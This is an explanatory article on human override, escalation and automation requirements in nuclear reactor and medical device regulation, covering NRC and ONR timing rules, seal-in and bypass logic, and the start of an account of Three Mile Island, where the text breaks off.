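# Human override and escalation requirements in nuclear and medical device regulation

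## What do deferring, overriding and escalating mean in nuclear and medical device rules?

Human override and escalation requirements determine which actions an automatic system takes by itself, which actions the people responsible for it must be able to start or stop, and when it must pass a decision to them. Civil nuclear power and medical devices have long had such rules. In both fields, a machine can react faster and more steadily than a person, a wrong or missing action can kill, and someone is often near enough to catch the mistake. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices.

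A machine defers when it leaves an action to a person. A person overrides a machine by stopping, blocking or changing what it is doing. Escalating means passing a decision from a machine to a person, or from one person to another with more authority, as when a nurse calls a physician.

### Four things "human in control" can mean

The phrase "human in control" covers at least four arrangements, and one reactor or one insulin pump can contain all of them.

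Some nuclear and medical systems act without human approval. A reactor's trip system shuts the reactor down by driving control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. The NRC describes it as starting automatically to keep the fuel within specified limits. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the flow of insulin, even while the wearer sleeps. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) includes such systems among its examples of physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure a bodily variable and automatically adjust treatment in response.

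In other cases a person can start the action, which nuclear engineers call manual initiation. After a large pipe break, pumps push water from a storage tank into the reactor. When the tank runs low, the pumps must switch to the water that has pooled at the bottom of the containment building. NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) refers reviewers to a test of whether the timing margins are wide enough for operators to make the switch by hand. Similarly, the wearer of an insulin system commands an extra dose before a meal because the sensor would register the rise in glucose too late.

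A start button is a backup if the automatic system also starts the action. If nothing else starts it, the action depends on a person noticing in time that it is needed. At a reactor, pressing the button is then a credited operator action, meaning that the plant's safety analysis relies on it to keep an accident within limits.

A person may also be able to stop the machine. The wearer of an insulin pump can suspend delivery at any moment. For reactors, the NRC published the final version of Part 53, its licensing framework for new designs, in March 2026. As printed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, Part 53 permits load following (letting the plant's output track demand from the grid) only if something can immediately refuse a demand that might challenge safe operation. This doesn't have to be an operator. It can also be an automated control system, or a protection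 system with extra-cautious settings. Stopping a safety action already under way is deliberately made hard by seal-in, a circuit logic that keeps the action going until it is complete.

Finally, the machine can give control back to a person. If the glucose sensor fails, an insulin system typically stops adjusting the dose, switches to a preset rate (its fallback mode) and alerts the wearer. A reactor's feedwater controller can likewise switch to manual when its water-level signals become unreliable, leaving the operator to control the level.

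These arrangements require different things of people. To start an action, a person has to notice that nothing has happened, and to stop one, they have to be confident enough to judge that the machine is wrong. A person who is handed back control doesn't choose when it happens and may have been paying attention to something else.

### Reactors: control systems, safety systems and the operator

A power reactor has automatic control systems and automatic safety systems, and an operator has much more freedom with the control systems. Control systems keep the plant running by regulating pressure, water level and power from minute to minute. Safety systems are designed to respond to accidents. NRC guidance for smaller, non-power facilities makes the same distinction between protective functions, such as scramming (shutting down fast), and control functions, such as monitoring reactivity and pressure.

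The formal definition comes from IEEE 603, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, repeats it. A safety system is one that the plant relies on, during and after an accident that its designers had to plan for, to secure at least one of these:

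- an unbroken boundary around the reactor coolant;
- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down;
- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the site to radiation.

The protection system is the part of this equipment that detects trouble and sends the signals. It runs from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices it triggers. Pumps, valves and power supplies beyond those terminals belong to the wider safety system. The NRC notes that IEEE 603 applies directly to ordinary control systems only in requiring that they and safety systems be independent of each other. The standard therefore gives little guidance on how the feedwater controller that drops into manual should hand over to a person.

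A design-basis accident is one that designers must assume will happen and show that the plant can withstand, such as the break of a main coolant pipe. Federal regulations define a plant's "design bases" as the functions that each piece of equipment must perform and the values that bound its design, some of which come from calculating the effects of a postulated accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, reprinted the definition in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999).

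The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Under the NRC review guidance, the analyst assumes that equipment without safety-grade qualification fails wherever its failure would make the outcome worse, and works wherever its working would make the outcome worse. The analyst then adds every failure that the accident itself would cause, plus one more chosen arbitrarily. The safety system must still perform its function under all these assumptions.

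Reactor operators and senior operators must hold a licence from the NRC. The eCFR defines a reactor's "controls" as the apparatus whose manipulation directly affects its reactivity or power level. The company that runs the plant may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate these controls, with a few exceptions such as supervised trainees. A senior operator can also direct the work of other operators, so operators can escalate decisions within the control room.

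### Devices: risk management and the routes to market

Each medical device manufacturer works out its own set of possible accidents, rather than starting from a prescribed set, through risk management that usually follows the international standard ISO 14971. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an excess of insulin. The manufacturer estimates the risk by combining the severity of the harm with its probability. It then controls the risk in a fixed order of preference, with safer design first, protective measures such as dose limits and alarms second, and warnings and instructions last. An alarm's priority depends on how severe the harm would be and how soon it would begin. The order of controls matters for human override because telling the user to watch for trouble is the weakest control.

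For closed-loop devices the FDA recommends looking for hazards in the patient, in the device and in its use. Patients respond differently to the same drug, and one patient's response can shift with a meal or another treatment. Sensors drift and signals arrive late. The hazards of use are the ones that bear most directly on who is in control. A user can slip from an active role into a passive one, and the FDA names four errors that may follow:

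- complacency, or watching the device less closely because it seems reliable;
- automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automatic system says without checking it;
- loss of situational awareness, when the user no longer knows the state of the patient or the device;
- skill degradation, when users forget how to do what the device has been doing for them.

On this view a person standing by is a safeguard whose quality the device itself can erode.

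How much of this the FDA examines before sale depends on the device's class, which reflects its risk. The lightest of the three main routes is the 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type. For moderate-risk devices, it also sets special controls, which are binding requirements for every device of that type, and later products can then use the 510(k) route. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk class, requires the manufacturer to show with its own scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective.

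The FDA has reviewed insulin systems through different routes as regulators have become more familiar with them. It approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G through premarket approval in 2016, and in 2019 it granted a De Novo request for Tandem's Control-IQ, an algorithm that adjusts insulin automatically. Similar controllers can now use the 510(k) route. Two devices that do much the same thing can therefore face different legal requirements depending on the year each reached the market.

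### Who writes the rules, and how far they bind

Statutes, regulations, technical standards that regulations have adopted, and guidance may describe human control in nearly identical words, but they differ in legal force.

| Layer | Reactors (United States) | Devices (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Regulation | Title 10, Part 50, with its General Design Criteria | Title 21, Part 820, on quality management |
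| Standard written into regulation | IEEE 603-1991 | ISO 13485:2016, since 2 February 2026 |
| Guidance | NRC Standard Review Plan | FDA closed-loop guidance |

The General Design Criteria are the broad design requirements for reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added them to Part 50 as an appendix in *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Engineers wrote IEEE 603 as a voluntary standard, and the NRC later made it legally binding by citing it in a regulation. In *Amendment to SECY-98-294*, Travers (1999), the agency's executive director for operations, submitted the final text of that rule to the commissioners. Commenters had objected that a compulsory new standard would force changes on plants already running. US nuclear regulation calls such a change a backfit and allows it only under specific conditions. The NRC staff conceded, and the standard became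 mandatory for new plants and voluntary for existing ones.

The rule depends on a plant's age. For applications filed on or after 13 May 1999, the NRC requires safety systems to meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Plants with construction permits from between January 1971 and that date may follow either IEEE 603 or its predecessor, IEEE 279. For older plants, the protection system need only match the terms on which the plant was licensed.

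The NRC can also adopt only part of a standard. In the 2025 proposal to move to the 2018 edition, it would make only the first sentence of the clause on common-cause failure binding. A common-cause failure is a single defect that disables several supposedly independent channels at once. The first sentence requires designers to address such failures, and the NRC treats the rest of the clause as advice on how to do so. Other standards that IEEE 603 cites do not become mandatory either. As of 1 September 2026, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 30 October for the final rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a much larger revision, a 553-page proposal of July 2026 that would rewrite much of Part 50, so some of these provisions may soon change.

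FDA and NRC guidance is not formally binding, but ignoring it takes work in practice. The FDA states that a manufacturer may take a different approach from the one in its closed-loop guidance if that approach satisfies the law. The agency uses "should" in guidance for recommendations, and it wants manufacturers to justify which ones they consider relevant. The NRC's Standard Review Plan has a similar disclaimer. However, an applicant must identify where its design departs from the plan and explain how the alternative meets the regulations.

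Other jurisdictions divide binding rules from guidance differently. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces conditions attached to each site licence. Its inspectors judge designs against published Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance, but the law requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that countries may adopt but that don't generally bind them. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is directly binding in every member state. Its highest risk class includes therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems. An insulin controller classed as moderate risk in the United States can therefore fall into the highest risk class in the European Union.

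### Levels of automation

Regulators also borrow terms from engineering psychology. The FDA uses "level of automation" to describe how much the user takes part when a device senses, processes and acts on a patient's data. The idea goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which proposed ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out an action if the person approves, and at the sixth, it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. At the highest, the computer does the whole job and may never tell the person.

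Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. A plain glucose monitor automates the gathering and some of the analysis, while the wearer decides on and injects the insulin. An automated insulin system covers all four stages for background insulin, but a person still makes much of the mealtime decision.

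Such scales are good at describing who does what, but a regulator also needs other information, such as whether the person has enough time to intervene. At level six, the person is supposed to have enough time, but the scale provides no way to check this. Systems that allow thirty seconds and thirty minutes can get the same rating, although a reviewer might accept one and reject the other. A safety reviewer has to compare the time available before harm with the time people need to notice, decide and act.

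The scale also leaves out reversibility. A ventilator that raises a patient's oxygen slightly can lower it again a moment later. Nobody can remove insulin from the body after a pump has delivered it, though sugar can counter the effect if someone acts soon enough. Yet both devices may be at the same level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens told designers to consider the consequences of a wrong action when choosing how much to automate, but that advice is separate from the scale, so a device's level doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

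## When must a reactor protect itself without waiting for an operator?

A reactor must protect itself against the fastest faults, because regulators have decided in advance that nobody could respond soon enough. For slower faults, regulators differ. British and international bodies say a plant should be able to manage without its operators for about 30 minutes. The United States has no general figure, and the NRC judges manual actions case by case.

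### Automatic by default in the United States

The basic US requirement is Criterion 20 of the General Design Criteria. The protection system must automatically activate the systems needed, including the control rods, to keep the fuel within its design limits during "anticipated operational occurrences". These are upsets expected at least once in a plant's life, such as a turbine trip or the loss of power from the grid. The protection system must also detect accident conditions and start the equipment that responds to them.

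Criterion 20 sets a required result rather than a response time, so how fast the system must act depends on the physics of the plant. An operator could not respond in time to a fault that could take the fuel to its limits within seconds, but the case for automatic action is less obvious when the same damage would take an hour.

IEEE 603, the standard for reactor safety systems, covers the cases where a plant relies on people. As NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) explains, clause 4.5 describes the minimum criteria for allowing operators to start and control protective actions by hand. For each such action, the designer has to document:

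- when, and in what plant conditions, operators may control the action manually;
- why it is acceptable to rely on manual control alone;
- the environment in which the operators will have to work, during accidents as well as normal running;
- which readings the control room must display so that they can act.

Clause 4.5 also leaves the minimum time to the designer, who must propose one and defend it. The NRC expects these design documents to agree with the plant's accident analysis, so a reviewer can check whether an accident would leave operators that much time. The American Nuclear Society has a voluntary standard on the timing of operator actions, ANSI/ANS-58.8, but the NRC has not written it into its regulations.

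### The 30-minute convention

In Britain, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, defines a fault as fast-acting if it typically needs a response in less than 30 minutes. For these faults, safety systems should start and do their job without human help. Where people have to step in later, the automatic equipment should be able to handle the fault unaided for about the first 30 minutes. This affects the size of the equipment as well as the control logic, because a plant might need a bigger water tank to last the half hour.

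The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes for reactors, but counts from the event that begins the accident. ONR counts from when the control room first shows that the plant needs a safety system. These moments are close together in many accidents, but not when a fault takes time to become apparent. If a leak takes ten minutes to trigger an alarm, operators then have 20 minutes left under WENRA's rule and 30 under ONR's. The British position may change, because the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) counts the half hour "from the fault".

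The IAEA is less definite. Its design requirements require only that the time between detecting an accident and having to act be "sufficiently long". Its guide to safety analysis gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as example figures, which each plant must justify. ONR describes the guide as requiring at least 30 minutes, which is firmer than the IAEA wording it quotes.

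To apply the convention, ONR uses a timeline that begins when the control room learns of the problem. The plant's owner estimates how long operators need to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response. However short that estimate is, the safety case can't normally count on them to begin acting before 30 minutes have passed. If they need longer than 30 minutes to get ready, the longer time applies. They must then finish before the last moment at which the safety system could start and still bring the plant to a safe state:

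*the longer of 30 minutes and the preparation time, plus the time to carry out the action, must be less than the time available.*

Suppose operators need 12 minutes to work out what is wrong and 6 minutes to start a pump that must be running by minute 25. On a realistic estimate, they finish at minute 18, with 7 minutes to spare. Under the convention, operator action doesn't count before minute 30, so they are assumed to finish at minute 36, and the designer has to automate the pump or find a way to extend the time available. If the pump were needed only by minute 40, the manual action would be acceptable, and the 18 minutes between the end of diagnosis and minute 30 would be a margin against errors in the estimate.

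The convention assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they may be under stress and face many alarms and readings before they understand the situation. The risk falls as they get more time to think. This is plausible, but ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for each accident and plant. ONR presents the figure as a design rule, intended to make designers provide enough automation that an early mistake matters less.

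ONR also warns that time may not be the main influence on performance. Operators could do worse in half an hour with confusing displays and a poor procedure than in ten minutes with good ones. Meeting the convention therefore doesn't prove that a manual action will work. The plant's owner still has to support that claim with task analysis and, where appropriate, simulator trials.

The convention has several exceptions, and most follow from its purpose of protecting time for diagnosis. A crane driver who sees a load start to slip is already paying attention and has one simple response, stopping the crane, so ONR accepts that a safety case might credit the driver with acting in much less than 30 minutes. Owners of simpler nuclear facilities can argue that the convention has limited value for them. During a long accident, the 30 minutes don't restart each time new information arrives, though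 the owner must still show that people have enough time for each later task.

Work outside the control room can take longer than the convention suggests. If the control room sends someone to open a valve, ONR expects the analysis to allow at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself. A flat allowance of 60 minutes may be useful early in a design, but ONR cautions that it may be too short.

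Older plants can also depart from the half-hour convention, but ONR then asks for more evidence. The owner must explain why automating the action isn't reasonably practicable and show that the time allowed for operators includes a margin. Operators should have unmistakable alarms, a simple and well-practised action, and feedback showing whether it worked. ONR doesn't apply the convention to estimates of overall accident probability, or to severe accidents beyond the design basis, where analysts use realistic timings instead. But it advises "considerable caution" about early actions in severe accidents, since operators will have met such events only in exercises and perhaps on simulators of limited accuracy.

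The convention limits only what the plant's safety may depend on. An operator who recognises a problem before the automatic system does can still start the safety system, and can step in if it fails.

### Switching from stored to recirculated water

One example of how the NRC decides without a fixed figure is the switch that a pressurised water reactor's emergency pumps must make from the storage tank to the containment sump after a pipe break. The NRC's *Issue 24*, an entry in its catalogue of unresolved safety questions, describes the risks of switching at the wrong time. The plant loses the pumps if the tank runs dry before the switch, and the sump may not hold enough water to supply them if the switch is too early. Operators therefore have a window for the switch, and its timing depends on the size of the break.

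The switch also takes several steps in a set order. NRC (1997) described a semi-automatic version in which the equipment opens the valves between the sump and one set of pumps, starts the cooling water for their heat exchangers and connects the suction lines of the higher-pressure pumps. It closes the line from the tank only when the sump valves are fully open, so water keeps flowing to the core. With a manual system, the operators have to get this sequence right while the tank is draining.

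NRC staff had doubts about some of the manual designs that they reviewed. The procedures were so complex that the staff questioned whether an operator could carry them out correctly in the time allowed, with the information on display. Even so, NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-6* (2016) accepts a manual switch, as "not ideal" but sufficient, if:

- operators can start the transfer as a whole, at the level of the system;
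- the instruments and displays let them make the correct decision at the correct time;
- an operator who makes a mistake has enough time and information to correct it;
- the consequences of the mistake are acceptable.

The condition about correcting mistakes requires enough time for a wrong attempt, the discovery that it was wrong, and another attempt. A plant would fail this condition if operators had only enough time to make the switch on the first try, even if they nearly always succeeded. The 30-minute convention delays the assumed start of the action but doesn't explicitly allow time for a second try.

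The NRC prefers an automatic switch and expects one in standard designs that a developer submits for general approval. For existing plants, it had to decide whether the improvement was worth the cost. Issue 24 compares the options using estimates that express public risk in man-rem, a measure of collective radiation dose. One man-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.

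| Type of switch | Core melts per million reactor-years | Public risk (man-rem per reactor-year) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Semi-automatic | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Fully automatic | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Partial automation provides most of the benefit. Over the remaining life of an average plant, either option would prevent 125 to 130 man-rem of radiation exposure at a cost of $272,000, or a little over $2,000 per man-rem. The NRC considered these numbers too uncertain to settle the matter and commissioned a more detailed study.

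In *Estimated Net Value and Uncertainty for Automating ECCS Switchover at PWRs*, Brideau, Comes and colleagues (1996) examined each instruction in a representative plant's emergency procedure for switchover of the emergency core cooling system (ECCS). They found that making the switchover semi-automatic would prevent about 17 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, more than ten times the earlier estimate. The important human errors included never entering the right procedure and disabling both of the plant's redundant sets of pumps at once. Yet they put the chance that the change would cost less than $1,000 per person-rem of radiation exposure avoided at only about 20%.

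The NRC closed the issue in 1995 without a new requirement. It said 20-year licence extensions would not change its conclusion, but that conclusion concerned the semi-automatic switch. For a fully automatic switch, Brideau and colleagues put the chance of meeting the $1,000 benchmark at about 50% without an extension and over 95% with one. Most US reactors have since had their licences extended. The calculations were rough and used optimistic assumptions, but they suggest that the option with the better economic case received the less thorough analysis. They don't show that the NRC was wrong.

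### Generic Issue B-17: the search for a general time limit

In 1978 the NRC identified a problem that went beyond the recirculation switch. The question was whether to set a general time criterion for operator actions that safety depends on, and which of those actions to automate. The NRC numbered this problem B-17 and included in it a similar question about manual and automatic actions, *Issue 27*.

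NRC's *Item B-17* includes a rough estimate, made by the staff in March 1982, of what such a criterion would achieve. The staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful period just after an accident begins and once in 1,000 later on. The 30-minute convention is based on the same belief that stress makes operators less reliable early in an accident.

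The rest of the calculation runs as follows:

1. The staff put the total risk from US reactors, over their remaining lives, at 280,000 man-rem. They attributed 40% of it, or 112,000 man-rem, to operator error.
2. They divided this equally between the short term and the long term, which gives 56,000 man-rem for each.
3. In the short term, operators took 10% of the emergency actions, and the new criterion would automate half of those. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 removes 99% of the associated risk. The saving is 56,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2,800 man-rem.
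4. In the long term, operators took 50% of the actions, and the criterion would automate a fifth of those. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of the risk. The saving is 56,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 5,000 man-rem.

The total dose avoided is 7,800 man-rem. The staff counted costs of $14.3 million for design work at 143 plants, $53.7 million for equipment and installation, and $4 million for the NRC. The total cost is $72 million, or about $9,200 per man-rem avoided.

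The calculation seems to discount the same risk twice. It multiplies 112,000 man-rem, which is already the risk from operator error alone, by the share of actions that operators take. Without that step, automating half of the operators' short-term actions would save about 27,700 man-rem, and automating a fifth of their long-term actions would save about 10,100. The cost would fall to roughly $1,900 per man-rem, and most of the benefit would come from the short-term actions, where operators are under the most pressure, instead of the long-term ones.

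A factor of five is small compared with the uncertainty the staff acknowledged. They called their treatment of operator error subjective and said that a more specific analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by one to two orders of magnitude in either direction. At the widest, the cost could be anywhere between about $90 and $920,000 per man-rem, a range too wide to justify a requirement or rule one out. The NRC gave the issue medium priority and recommended a more rigorous analysis once researchers had developed specific criteria.

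It closed the issue in 2000 with no new or revised requirement. By then, the staff concluded, measures that plants had taken in response to other rules had dealt with the safety concern:

- stricter operator training and licensing, including simulators that match the plant;
- training programmes built systematically around the tasks that staff perform;
- emergency procedures based on symptoms, so that operators can respond to what the instruments show without first identifying the accident;
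- a completed study at every operating plant of its own vulnerability to severe accidents.

None of these measures sets a time limit. The first three make operators more reliable, which weakens the case for replacing them with automation. If better training and procedures had cut the short-term failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the short-term dose reduction from automation would have dropped from 2,800 man-rem to about 250 by the staff's method. The NRC's published summary does not give a figure for how much training improved operators' reliability.

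Meanwhile, the NRC had been requiring plants to automate particular actions without setting a general criterion. When the staff estimated the cost of B-17, they assumed that newer plants would need to spend only half as much on equipment as older ones, because existing requirements already made recirculation and the start of emergency feedwater automatic at the newer plants. The American approach therefore produced some of the automation that a time limit would have, but left older plants with more manual actions.

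### What automation costs

An automatic system can act when it shouldn't. The NRC took up the recirculation issue partly because of four such spurious actuations at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1980. A false switch to the sump during a real accident could leave the pumps without water, which is the failure the system exists to prevent. In the NRC's estimates, spurious actuations cancelled some, but far from all, of the benefit of automating the switch. Those estimates cover one function at one type of plant, and the balance could be different for an action that does more damage when it happens by mistake, such as automatic boron injection.

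Under the ONR draft, designers should keep spurious actuations to a minimum. When they analyse one, they should assume that the defect that caused it has also disabled all the system's other safety functions, and so treat it as a possible loss of protection.

Retrofitting is difficult too. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the owner proposed a semi-automatic switch between 1983 and 1986, and resolving discrepancies in the design took until 1989. In 1997 NRC inspectors still found issues with how the tank drained and how the switch worked.

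Software creates a more serious problem, because it can undermine the redundancy that gives automatic systems their high calculated reliability. Suppose each channel of a protection system fails once in 100 demands and any one channel can do the job. If the channels fail independently, two will fail together once in 10,000 demands and three once in a million. But if they all run the same program, and a programming error defeats it once in 10,000 demands, the system will fail at least that often, however many channels the designer adds. The NRC warns that programming errors can defeat redundancy in this way, and that software failures come from design errors and don't follow the random pattern engineers use to predict hardware failures.

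Designers can protect against a shared fault by adding a different kind of protection. For example, US regulations require pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment, diverse from the reactor trip system, that automatically starts emergency feedwater if the reactor fails to shut down. However, the added equipment could itself act by mistake.

Shared faults remain a problem when a person replaces the machine. An operator who misreads the situation can disable both sets of pumps, as Brideau and colleagues found, much as a programming error can disable every channel. Unlike software, an operator may notice and correct the mistake, given time, so the NRC's condition about recovering from errors is especially important for the manual switch.

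These drawbacks weaken the case for automation less when the action must be fast. In the B-17 calculation, suppose that automatic controls fail once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 10,000. They would still be ten times as reliable as an operator in the first minutes of an accident, so most of the short-term benefit would remain. In the long term they would be no more reliable than the operator, and the benefit would disappear. The case for automating fast actions therefore holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about the machine, while the case for automating slow ones depends on reliability figures that are hard to establish for software.

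## When may an operator stop an automatic safety action?

A reactor operator can start a protective action at any time, but may normally stop one only after it has run to completion or when a written procedure calls for stopping it earlier. Shutting down a healthy reactor means losing some electricity, whereas cutting off the cooling water to a damaged one can melt the core. Designers therefore build switches and circuits that make protective actions easier to start than to stop. Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, procedures have also listed what operators must check before they stop emergency cooling.

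### Starting an action by hand

Regulatory Guide 1.62 describes the manual controls that US regulators will accept for starting protective actions. In the original version (AEC, 1973), the Atomic Energy Commission asked for control-room switches within easy reach that each start a whole protective action, such as shutting down the reactor or sealing the containment building. It also asked that no single failure prevent both the operator and the automatic system from starting the action.

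The guide also required the manual start to depend on a minimum of equipment. The AEC rejected the argument that a plant could meet this requirement with its existing switches for individual pumps and valves, because an operator using them would also have to start the supporting systems, set the valves and get the order right. For example, a pump started against a closed valve delivers no water. A system-level switch therefore has to do everything the automatic signal would do. Once the operator has used it, the action must go to completion, as if the automatic system had started it.

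The manual and automatic paths should also share as little equipment as possible, ideally only the pumps and valves and the devices that move them. NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the guide, applied this to digital systems. The manual controls should join the circuit after the computer's outputs, so that a software fault can't block the operator's command.

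The NRC staff also wanted operators to start each "division" (an independent set of safety equipment) separately. They explained the changes to the agency's advisers at a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009). Charles Brown, the chairman, pointed out that a single switch for all four divisions is a single point of failure. Separate switches remove that weakness but require more wiring and more operator actions.

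Brown also questioned a change that replaced the advice about minimising shared equipment with a new passage about diversity. He argued that people worried about the automatic equipment failing shouldn't send the manual command through it. He compared a good manual control to a switch in the power lines to the control-rod mechanisms, which shuts the plant down even if nothing else works. An NRC reviewer explained that the issue had come up because some new reactor designs used shared equipment for manual and automatic starts.

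The NRC announced the finished revision in June 2010 (NRC, 2010). In January 2016, NRC staff recommended revising it again within a year, but the 2010 version is still the latest on the NRC's list of guides. The only later activity listed is a 2017 review that identified issues for future consideration.

### From signal to reset

Suppose a pipe leaks and the pressure in the reactor's cooling system falls. Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603 requires the protective action that follows to continue until it is complete. A typical system would start emergency water injection in these steps:

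1. Several channels measure the pressure, and each one trips if its reading falls below a set value.
2. Logic circuits count the tripped channels and send a start signal if enough of them agree, for example two out of four.
3. A seal-in circuit holds the signal. In a simple version, the signal closes a relay, which then keeps itself closed.
4. Valves move and pumps start in the required order until the sequence is complete.
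5. The start signal remains in force until an operator deliberately resets it.

Seal-in is necessary because a protective action can clear the condition that triggered it. The injected water may raise the pressure above the set value while the pipe is still leaking. Without seal-in, the pumps would then stop, the pressure would fall, and the pumps would have to start again, with a risk of failure at each restart.

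NRC guidance lets designers delay the seal-in for a set time or until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, as long as the system still responds fast enough. A brief electrical disturbance then doesn't have to commit the plant to a full injection.

The pumps may need to run for hours after the sequence is complete, because the accident may not be over. Resetting the signal should give operators control of individual pumps and valves without stopping or moving any of them. In 1980 the NRC asked plants to check this, because at some of them a reset alone could return safety equipment to its normal position. Under the NRC's review guidance, a safety computer that restarts after a power failure should likewise not move equipment out of its safe state unless it receives a valid safety signal. Operators decide on any other change, following procedures. Some equipment, such as the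 one-way valves in certain newer reactors, can't return to its earlier position at all.

Some of the engineers voting on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603 asked whether requiring deliberate operator action to return the system to normal would rule out automatic termination. The revised text distinguished controlling a protective action, which includes ending it, from returning the system to normal. An injection pump could therefore shut off at a high water level and restart at a low one without anyone resetting the system. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) later addressed the same subject.

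Safety equipment can also stop to protect itself, for instance when a pump motor overheats. The draft of Regulatory Guide 1.62 would allow such interlocks to interrupt a protective action. In Issue 110, another unresolved safety question, NRC staff described the trade-off. Keeping every protective trip active makes the equipment more likely to survive, but some trips would stop it for conditions that don't threaten it, and false trips could complicate the operators' recovery from an accident. Some of these devices need a reset before the equipment can restart. *Resetting Protective Devices*, which is general operating guidance and not an NRC rule, advises operators to understand and correct the cause before they reset anything. That is sensible in normal operation, but during an accident the core may need the pump's water before anyone has found the cause.

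### Bypasses

A bypass prevents a protective action from starting, so it could undo the protection that seal-in provides. The rules allow two kinds.

An operating bypass blocks a signal that would be wrong for the plant's current state. During a normal shutdown, for example, reactor pressure falls below the value that would start emergency injection, so operators may block that signal to prevent an unnecessary start. When the plant returns to conditions in which the signal matters, the bypass must come off automatically, so protection doesn't depend on anyone remembering to restore it. The NRC interprets this to mean that the operator "shall have no role in such removal". NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), a draft on the predecessor standard, has the same rule.

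A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair. If one of four channels is out, the system can still work with the other three, but its reliability depends on how the fourth is handled. The NRC expects a computer that detects a failed instrument to put the affected channel into a safe state, such as a trip, unless the operator has already bypassed it. Tripping the channel counts as one vote for action, while bypassing it removes its vote and changes the logic from two out of four to two out of three.

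Suppose that each working channel has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real accident, and a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false signal over some period. If the channels fail independently, the results are:

| State of the fourth channel | Working channels that must trip | Chance of missing an accident | Chance of a false start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Bypassed | 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
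| Tripped | 1 of 3 | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 |

In this example, a bypass makes the system about 75 times more likely to miss an accident. A trip makes it less likely to miss one, but raises the chance of a false start to 3%. An owner who wants to avoid unnecessary shutdowns has a reason to prefer the bypass, so the limits on bypassing can't depend on the owner's convenience. The NRC checks them against the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence.

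The NRC also expects plants to restrict the means of bypassing a safety function to qualified staff who have the control-room operator's permission. Plants typically put locks and alarms on the doors of safety cabinets or restrict entry to the rooms. For digital systems, reviewers also consider access through networks and maintenance equipment. The control room needs a display showing which safety systems are bypassed or inoperable. While the reactor is at power, the NRC doesn't accept tests that require staff to disconnect wires or install jumpers, temporary connections that route a signal around part of a circuit. A forgotten jumper could leave a safety function disabled without any indication in the control room.

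### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, showed that operators could defeat a correct automatic action while following their training. It began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

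About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, which pumps water into the reactor. A few minutes later, the operators took control of the pumps and cut back the flow. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to absorb changes in pressure. Their training had stressed never letting the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control.

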